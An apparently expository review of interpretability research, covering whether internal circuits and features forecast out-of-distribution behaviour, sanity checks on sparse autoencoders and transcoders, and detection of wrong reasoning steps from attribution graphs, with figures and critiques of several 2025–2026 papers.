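Readability did not correlate with performance on any of the tasks, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Features were easier to read when they were active in a small part of the image, and when the model grouped images into broad categories much as people do. The four general-purpose models, which developers adapt to many tasks, were all harder to read than a model of the same size trained only to classify labelled photographs. Participants were most confident when describing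 the features of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, but DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six on the clicking test.

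## Internal patterns that forecast behaviour on new inputs

Class separation and readability scores summarise a network in a few numbers. Researchers can also look for a particular mechanism inside a network and use it to forecast how the network will treat inputs unlike its training data. Chou and colleagues argue that studying individual mechanisms often doesn't give useful warning of failures in practice. In small networks, however, it has produced fairly good forecasts, sometimes from mechanisms that don't cause the behaviour they predict.

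### Two rules for judging brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training strings equally well. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, a string of length n is true under the

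- counting rule if o(n) = c(n);
- nesting rule if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Only in the test on new strings |

The last string has two brackets of each kind, but its first three symbols contain one opening bracket and two closing ones, so it breaks the nesting rule.

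The networks had one to three layers and differed in width, weight decay, random starting weights and the order of the training data. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues gave each network 1,000 new strings on which the rules disagree. A network that always counts labels all of these true, whereas one that always checks nesting labels them all false. Of the 270 networks, 66 labelled every new string true and 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, a difference that could not be predicted from their accuracy on familiar strings.

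Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified the new strings by the first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would have caused many mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks kept a circuit from early in training and learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

### Heads that track violations

An attention head is the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier positions, giving each one a weight. Li and colleagues looked at these weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They called a symbol a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, only the third symbol is a violation. A head that gives the four symbols weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 distinguishes the violation, because a threshold of 0.5 separates it from the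 others. A head can also distinguish violations by giving them less weight than every other symbol. Li and colleagues counted a head as tracking violations if it did one or the other on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other symbols.

A network that only counts brackets has no obvious use for this information, so such a head should be a sign that the network has learned the nesting rule. None of the one-layer networks had one, and none of them learned to check nesting. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings false, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the deeper networks that labelled most of the new strings false, 68% had the head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks because many deeper networks learned the nesting rule anyway, and only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned clearly towards counting.

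Li and colleagues also tested the forecast on networks left out when fitting their predictors. The table shows how often each predictor would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
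| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already tested networks with the same settings can therefore forecast better from the settings than from the networks' internal patterns. Looking inside helps when the settings are new, but the forecast doesn't depend on finding an interpretable attention head. The attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, don't refer to nesting, yet they predicted the rule at least as well.

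### A head that works against the rule it predicts

Violation-tracking heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads did so only when the last symbol was a violation, and otherwise favoured the other symbols. Of the networks with a violation-tracking head, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads cause the nesting behaviour by making every head in a network spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. Networks whose heads detected violations in the new strings became worse at following the nesting rule, while networks with sign-matching heads became better, even though both types of head were about equally good predictors of whether a network followed the rule. Changing one head at a time gave weaker effects in the same directions.

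This reversal applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the new strings. A real forecast has to classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings. When heads were classified that way, removing the attention pattern tended to reduce nesting behaviour for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations when the strings changed. The experiment therefore shows that a good predictor can reduce the behaviour it predicts, but not that the heads used for the forecast usually did so.

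It is unclear why a network would have a head that interferes with its own rule. Weight decay usually removes what is left over from early training, but it made sign-matching heads more common. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or work properly on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

Ablation on familiar inputs alone would have revealed little about its effects on new ones. Ablating the attention pattern by evening it out lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A network may have backup mechanisms that compensate for a missing one on familiar inputs but not on unusual ones.

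Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 transformers trained to turn English statements into questions, each with about 19 million weights. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, as in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". A network could therefore learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one to the front. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces a question beginning with "Doesn't", and the second produces the correct question, which begins with "Does".

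In this task, the predictive attention head was one in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the networks without the head did so, and about 67% of all 79. The head is therefore a useful sign, but much less decisive than in the bracket task. Removing its attention pattern changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so the head neither helped nor hindered the networks in following the rule.

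An indicator of this kind is enough for choosing between trained networks, but anyone trying to make a network follow the nesting rule needs to know the cause, because strengthening a sign-matching head could have the opposite effect. Causes may also be better predictors, when researchers can find them. Li and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), in which features that affected a language model's behaviour predicted its errors on new inputs better than features that did not.

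The method also needs many similar networks already tested on the new inputs, because researchers use those results to identify which heads are informative. A company with a single large model has no such collection. Li and colleagues add that individual heads probably matter less in large models, and that readable structure is harder to find when nobody knows in advance which rules a model might have learned.

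### Comparing circuits across styles of image

Researchers can also forecast a network's behaviour on new inputs by checking whether it uses the same circuit for the same class in different kinds of image. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) measure this with the Circuit Alignment Score in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* For each class, they extract one circuit from, say, photographs and another from cartoons. They then compare every photograph circuit with every cartoon circuit, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 based on the small branching patterns of connections the two circuits share.

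With two classes, the result might be:

| | Dog circuit, cartoons | Guitar circuit, cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog circuit, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Guitar circuit, photographs | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The score is the average similarity for matching classes minus the average for different classes, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes between styles. For example, if the two dog circuits had a similarity of 0.4, the score would be 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.3. It also falls if the circuits of different classes become more alike.

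Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score for 48 networks. They used each combination of four designs and four training methods three times, once with no technique to limit memorisation and once with each of two standard techniques. The main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. They trained each network on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on the unseen style, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. CKA, SVCCA and RSA are standard ways to compare sets of activations.

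| Measure | PACS (7 classes) | Office-Home (65 classes) | DomainNet (345 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on new images in familiar styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Ordinary accuracy is the strongest competing predictor here, and circuit measures improve on it by 0.15 on PACS, much less than their lead over activation measures. The best network for the cartoon test was among the five with the highest circuit scores, while someone choosing by accuracy on familiar styles would have had to try seven networks to find it. The low scores for the activation measures are hard to interpret because the paper describes two different ways of calculating them.

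The score did more than detect the training method. Networks trained to use the same features in every style had high circuit scores and high accuracy, while ordinarily trained ones had low values of both, but the score also ranked different designs trained by the same method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. The result also does not come mainly from random variation in the extracted circuits. Circuits from two random samples of the same style differed by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different styles.

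### An unproved assumption and the data it needs

Banerjee and colleagues present the ranking as mathematically guaranteed, but their proof covers only part of the argument. Suppose two networks' scores differ by m when averaged over all possible styles, and the difference varies between styles with variance σ². The proof shows that an average over M randomly chosen styles ranks the pair wrongly with a probability of at most

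σ² / (M × m²)

If σ and m are both 0.1, the limit is one in three with three styles and one in twelve with twelve, so testing more styles makes the ranking by circuit score more dependable. That ranking matches the ranking by accuracy only if a network that is more accurate on new styles always has a higher circuit score.

Banerjee and colleagues explicitly assume this rather than prove it. They argue that a network with perfect accuracy in every style must have matching circuits, but the argument requires that, for any two styles, each class has some images that could belong to either. It is hard to think of an image that could be both a photograph and a pencil sketch. For imperfect networks, the evidence for the assumption is the measured correlation. The correlation of 0.88 shows that the assumption holds approximately for these networks but not strictly, which would require a correlation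 of 1.

The assumption could also fail badly for a network that relies on a shortcut, like the earlier one that recognised cows by the grass. That network could use the same circuit for photographs, paintings and cartoons of cows in fields, and so have a high circuit score despite the flaw.

Extracting the circuits takes labelled images, although the paper's abstract describes the forecast as coming "from a trained model's weights alone". For each class, the method switches off one unit at a time and records how far the network's score for that class falls, averaged over images with that label. On PACS, it keeps the 30 units per layer with the largest effects, then connects units in neighbouring layers if switching one off changes the other. The images have to come from at least two familiar styles, because with only one there is nothing to compare, and the correlation with accuracy drops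 to between about 0.4 and 0.5.

The method also starts from a frozen network and trains small added modules and a new output layer on the familiar styles. Most of the circuit's units are in these modules. The method needs no images from the new style, labelled or not, which helps a developer who can't collect them in advance. But a developer who has labelled images from several styles could leave one style out of training and measure accuracy on it directly.

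### Choosing a model and monitoring it

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives two measures from circuits in vision transformers. Dependency Depth Bias helps to choose between models before deployment on a new set of unlabelled images. The Circuit Shift Score estimates how well a deployed model is performing as its inputs change. On average, these measures correlated with performance 13.4% and 34.1% better, respectively, than existing indicators.

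The Circuit Shift Score measures the distance between a model's circuit on familiar images and its circuit on new ones. One version is based on which connections the two circuits share. If each circuit has 100 connections and they share 60, there are 140 distinct connections, and the distance is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57. Other versions compare the strengths of the connections. To decide how large a distance should trigger a warning, the researchers first apply artificial fog, noise, blur and style changes to images.

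For choosing between models, accuracy on familiar images is again almost as useful as the circuit measure. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives results for 12 tasks made from PACS, each with one image style for training and another for testing. Accuracy on the training style had an average rank correlation of about 0.88 with accuracy on the new style, compared with 0.90 for one version of the circuit measure, Dependency Depth Bias. That version did better on ten of the 12 tasks, but usually only slightly.

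Accuracy on familiar images was probably such a good predictor because the models varied so much. Some started from random weights and averaged 48% on familiar images, while others were pretrained on huge image collections and averaged over 90%. Among the good models, higher familiar accuracy did not always mean higher accuracy on new styles. Models pretrained on a large version of ImageNet averaged 96.6% on familiar styles and 67.7% on new ones, while one group based on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, averaged 92.1% and 69.5%. Comparing models with similar familiar accuracy, as Li and colleagues did, would better test whether circuits add information.

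### A failure in CLIP

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) used circuits to explain a failure they had already observed. They trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (very simple drawings). They tested the models on classes that had never appeared in the test style during training.

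Variety in the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% for models trained almost entirely on photographs to 30.1% for models also trained on the other styles. Models trained on more varied data also had more sparse autoencoder features in common between styles. Because Kempf and colleagues changed only the mixture of images and kept the amount of data similar, the results are good evidence that variety improves accuracy on new combinations. They are weaker evidence that sharing features improves accuracy, since variety may have caused both the sharing and the improvement.

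Quickdraw was the exception. A model trained on all the styles, including quickdraw drawings of some classes, recognised 50.7% of new quickdraw drawings from those classes but only 1.7% from the other classes. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, half of which named the image's style. Removing the style names brought the model's final activations for quickdraw closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on quickdraw drawings from the other classes fell to 0.7%.

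The difference was in the intermediate layers, where quickdraw images had activations less similar to those of same-class images in other styles and shared fewer important units with them. The circuits for quickdraw had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with 0.268 among the other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the model had learned partly separate circuits for quickdraw, so what it learned about a class from photographs or paintings didn't transfer to quickdraw images.

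This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is one failing style and a modest difference in similarity. The drawings are also so unlike the other images that their appearance might cause both the separate circuits and the errors. To test the explanation, researchers would need to make the model share more of its circuits without changing the training images, then see whether it recognised the unseen classes.

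The result also qualifies the case against activation measures. Kempf and colleagues used CKA to compare activations in intermediate layers, and it singled out quickdraw. Banerjee and colleagues argue that comparing activations can't reveal that a network has reached the same result in a different way, but their argument concerns activations near the output.

### Consistent circuits and tidy ones

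The image studies all look for computation that stays the same when the inputs change. Sun applies this idea to language models in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, and reports three case studies in which models that used a consistent circuit across inputs generalised better. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) define generalisation by how far a network's internal decision patterns move between training and test inputs.

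*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that finds more consistent circuits by leaving out units whose role is sensitive to changes in the images. The researchers found a class's circuit, then searched for it again using unusual images. The two circuits overlapped more than with standard methods, and overlap improved most on the image sets where accuracy improved most. However, the researchers measured the accuracy of the extracted circuits, so the results don't show that the full network was more reliable.

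These forecasts depend on which computation is present and whether it persists across inputs, rather than on how tidy the circuit is. A network could use the same large, tangled circuit for dogs in every style, or a neat circuit for photographs and an unrelated, equally neat one for sketches. Very small circuits sometimes forecast worse. When Banerjee and colleagues kept only five units per layer on PACS, their score's correlation with accuracy was 0.71. It rose to 0.88 with 30 units and fell to 0.83 with 164. On DomainNet, which has many more classes, 164 units worked best.

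*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuit sizes more directly, using further training to concentrate a language model's behaviour in fewer connections. The researchers ranked the original model's answers by how strongly a circuit favoured one option over another, and measured how well this ranking separated right answers from wrong ones. With equal numbers of connections, the condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894 and circuits from the original model 0.645, where guessing would score 0.5. But the original model's full circuits, which were 1.3 to 500 times larger than the condensed ones, often did better. On one task, a full circuit with 600 connections scored 0.907, and a condensed one with 104 scored 0.898. The original model's preference between the options would have scored perfectly, because the researchers used it to define the errors. The test therefore measures how well a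 small circuit can stand in for the model, and doesn't show that condensing the circuit makes the model err less.

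## Whether the readable structure belongs to the network or to the tool

Some of the evidence so far comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to describe another network. Gorton and Lewis inferred superposition from an autoencoder's error, Bereska and colleagues used one to count features, and Kempf and colleagues used one to compare image styles. If the readable features belong to the autoencoder rather than the network it describes, they can't reveal much about why that network is reliable. Results on class selectivity, class separation and attention heads avoid this problem because researchers measured them on the network itself.

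### What the stand-in leaves out

A sparse autoencoder replaces a layer's activations with a reconstruction, while a transcoder replaces a computation. Besides attention heads, language models contain blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Because the units in an MLP are hard to read, a transcoder learns to turn the same input **h** into the same output by way of a long list of features:

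**W**₂ φ(**W**₁**h** + **b**₁) + **b**₂ ≈ MLP(**h**)

**W**₁ and **b**₁ give each feature a strength, φ sets most of the strengths to zero, and **W**₂ and **b**₂ turn the rest into an output. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call both tools interpretable replacement networks and point out that many published interpretations describe the replacement instead of the model.

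The replacement is only approximate. Researchers usually report the share of variance it explains, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. If the variance is 10 and the average squared error is 1.5, the share is 0.85. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report this figure for one standard autoencoder design on the language model Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The unexplained 15% may be unimportant, or it may contain the feature behind a rare but serious mistake. For a single input, researchers can add the missing part back so that the model gives its original answer, but part of that answer then comes from a term nobody has interpreted.

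Even a perfect reconstruction could use the wrong features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. In the earlier translation example, an autoencoder could therefore merge "doctor" and "male" into one feature and still reconstruct the data just as accurately.

### Readable features in random networks

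A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test for learned features should give it a low score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) checks this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers replaced each model's weights with random numbers of similar size, then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the random version. A separate language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage had activated the feature.

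Trained and random networks scored similarly in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smaller ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

The likely reason is that the text already has structure. Even a random network assigns the word "lion" the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a "lion" feature that the network never learned. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The standard score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned structure, and they cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from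 trained networks than from random ones.

Probes have the same problem as autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The paper reports that a probe on BERT, an early language model, could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive, even though the model's weights were random.

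### Random features in trained networks

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised the tool while leaving the network unchanged. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

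Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. One restricted version kept the feature directions fixed at random values. Another let them move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

The second version almost matched ordinary autoencoders. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders, and its features scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90. It also did as well on an editing test, in which researchers transfer feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French.

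However, this version could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) in a new direction learned in training. Fully fixed directions explained only 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with roughly 0.73 for ordinary autoencoders. They matched ordinary autoencoders on one test, which looks for a single feature that identifies a concept such as a profession. Some of the more than 70,000 features will fit a concept by chance, so success on that test is weak evidence that a network has its own feature for the concept. The reconstruction and editing tests do at least distinguish learned directions from fully random ones.

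### Repeating the analysis

If an autoencoder finds the network's own features, a second one trained on the same activations should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the feature's direction. The two runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to describe, so readability did not guarantee that a feature would reappear. An older autoencoder design produced more consistent features across runs.

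Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. The figure may be higher partly because their autoencoders were smaller and they matched features by direction alone. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in small autoencoders. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or almost none. Removing the recurring features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

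The unstable features found in different runs pointed in different directions, but each run's set covered much the same region of activation space, so they weren't just noise. This resembles the rotated layer discussed earlier, in which the information stays the same but the axes change. A study could therefore reasonably claim that a network uses a region even when it can't claim that any one direction in it is a feature.

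Good reconstruction doesn't show that features are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token version, but only 2% of features strictly matched between the two. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

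### Rewording the input

A developer who uses features to monitor a model also needs them to stay the same when a user rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five model families with three strengths of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a medium one replaced every content word before a chosen target word, and in a major one a language model rewrote the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change, and measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists that share 10 features contain 30 different ones, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

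| Model and tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
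| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures are averages over layers, but not over real paraphrases. For each sentence, the researchers drew a box around the activations of its paraphrases, then searched the box for the point that changed the list most. The box can contain points that no paraphrase produces. If two paraphrases give (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, it also contains (1, 0). Real rewording may therefore disturb the features much less than these figures indicate. The paper's opening example is a request about how to "culture" a sample, which is said to lose its biological features after a trivial change of wording, but the features disappear at a point that the search found inside the box.

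Ladner and Althoff also measured how far each tool can differ from the part of the model it replaces. For a given box, they looked for δ, the largest possible error in any coordinate of the tool's output. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ, and a verification program proves an upper one. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the upper limit was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the model's own activations. Both limits rose in later layers, so overcautious proofs alone don't explain the growing error.

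They then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on its errors across the whole box. The proven limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, but the autoencoder reconstructed ordinary sentences somewhat less accurately. They could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay on the list. That guarantee is hard to interpret, because with 14 features active on average, a list of 20 usually has to include some inactive ones.

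Much of the instability may come from the model. Its next-token prediction changed on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and when a model processes two sentences differently, a faithful tool should show different features. A better test would use only paraphrases that leave the model's activations and output nearly unchanged, and check whether the features still change.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

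Analyzing the network directly doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Suppose units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit through A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one through B alone. Switching off only A changes nothing, as with the redundant dog units earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Requiring a circuit to be necessary as well as sufficient, as Gao and colleagues did for weight-sparse transformers, rules out these two circuits and leaves the one that contains both A and B.

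Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three units that had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also found two different algorithms that perfectly matched the network's internal states under intervention. Wider networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several functions at once had fewer. A language model is much larger but also learns many more tasks, so the effect of scale is hard to predict.

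*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Ablating the same units by setting their activations to zero or by replacing them with activations from other inputs gave completely different results. According to *Certified Circuits*, circuits can also change when researchers use different examples of the same behaviour.

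*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit has several valid descriptions at different levels of detail. Two explanations that differ only in their level of detail can therefore both be right. The problem is explanations at the same level that disagree about which parts matter.

### When an imperfect description is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic defence that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues did control their model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, even if another autoencoder would have divided up the activations differently.

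This is a good defence of using features to forecast or steer, but a weaker defence of the claim that a network is reliable because its internal structure is clean. That claim requires the structure to belong to the network itself. Plain probes and weight-sparse transformers don't need a stand-in for the network, but their results still need to be checked against random networks and alternative explanations.

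Before a study attributes readable structure to a network, it should pass these checks:

1. **Measure what is missing.** Put the reconstruction back into the network and report how its answers change, including on the unusual inputs where reliability is in question.
2. **Compare with random versions.** Run the same analysis on a network with random weights, and on the trained network with random feature directions. The real combination should do clearly better than both.
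3. **Repeat the analysis.** Use new starting weights and new examples, and report only the features or regions that recur. For a claim about networks in general, repeat it on other networks too. Most circuit studies examine only one, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out.
4. **Intervene on the network itself.** Test whether the structure is necessary as well as sufficient, use more than one kind of ablation, and look for other circuits that do the same job.
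5. **Separate the tool's instability from the network's.** When rewording changes the features, check whether it also changed the network's activations and answer.

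## Detecting single wrong answers from internal signals

The forecasts for bracket and image networks were of average performance on a set of inputs, so they can't identify individual mistakes. To find those, some researchers trace how a network computed a particular answer, and others train probes on its activations.

### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network reached one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens, and each arrow is weighted by how much one node contributed to another. For the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a simplified graph would have arrows from the word "Dallas" to a "Texas" feature, from the word "capital" to a "capital" feature, and from both features to the answer "Austin".

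To calculate the weights, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and freeze its attention at the values it had for this input. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so each score is the sum of its contributions. If "Austin" scores 10, for example, "Texas" might contribute 6, "capital" 3 and everything else 1. The graph describes the replacement model, not the original, and it doesn't explain why the attention heads collected information from some tokens rather than others.

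### Fingerprints of faulty reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether the graphs of wrong reasoning steps differ from those of correct ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, which wrote out its solutions step by step. Their method has four stages:

1. Replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
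2. Draw a graph for each reasoning step by tracing the largest contributions back from the model's output at the step's last token.
3. Keep the nodes and arrows that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise them as a list of numbers, the step's fingerprint.
4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to tell wrong steps from correct ones by their fingerprints.

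Some numbers in the fingerprint describe the whole graph, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token. Others describe the features' strength, influence and layers. The rest describe the graph's shape, including its density, which is the number of arrows divided by the number possible. The Dallas graph has five nodes and four of the 5 × 4 = 20 possible arrows, so its density is 0.2.

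The model worked on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems. Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with guessing scoring 0.5.

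| Method | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph fingerprint | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best method using only the output | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best method following activations across layers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Best plain probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The fingerprint includes the model's confidence, so it isn't purely internal. But removing all whole-graph numbers, including confidence, lowered the arithmetic score only to 0.90. Removing the numbers for individual features lowered it to 0.88. The graph's shape mattered least, since removing the numbers for it lowered the score to 0.91.

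The plain probes were surprisingly weak. On two of the three tasks they worked best at layer 0, before the model had processed the tokens. They may have done poorly on the true-or-false task because only about 250 of its steps were wrong, which is very few for a probe that uses 4,096 activations. A short fingerprint is easier to learn from so few errors. This explanation is less convincing for arithmetic, where the data contained nearly 1,900 wrong steps.

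Part of the signal was present before the model made the mistake. The classifier still scored 0.86 on arithmetic, and did as well as before on word problems, when it used graphs from the end of the previous step. It may have learned partly to recognise difficult steps, which is useful for prediction but doesn't explain what went wrong.

The fingerprints also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, below the best output-based method, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 0.44, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks raised the scores to 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on word problems, but only 0.65 on true-or-false expressions. A developer would therefore need labelled errors from each kind of task.

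Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct two of the errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a multiplication feature and the model stopped mishandling a minus sign. These cases show that single features can affect an error, but Zhao and colleagues give no success rate, and they say the method requires far too much computation for routine checking.

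Other researchers have built similar detectors. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies graph fingerprints to single lines of generated code, again including the model's confidence. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the graphs of 50 correct answers about images with those of 100 answers containing hallucinations (plausible statements that are false or have no basis in the input). *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that graphs of correlations between units predicted hallucinations better than the words of the question and answer alone, but doesn't present them as a competitive detector.

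*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found that two models' circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties between equally scored heads were broken at random. A fingerprint built from graph statistics such as sizes and counts could therefore be repeatable even if the components identified are not.

### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

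Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied models that look up documents before they answer. Such models often get a question wrong even when the documents contain the answer. The researchers compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three question-answering datasets. They merged the features at each token, so the graphs' arrows connect tokens.

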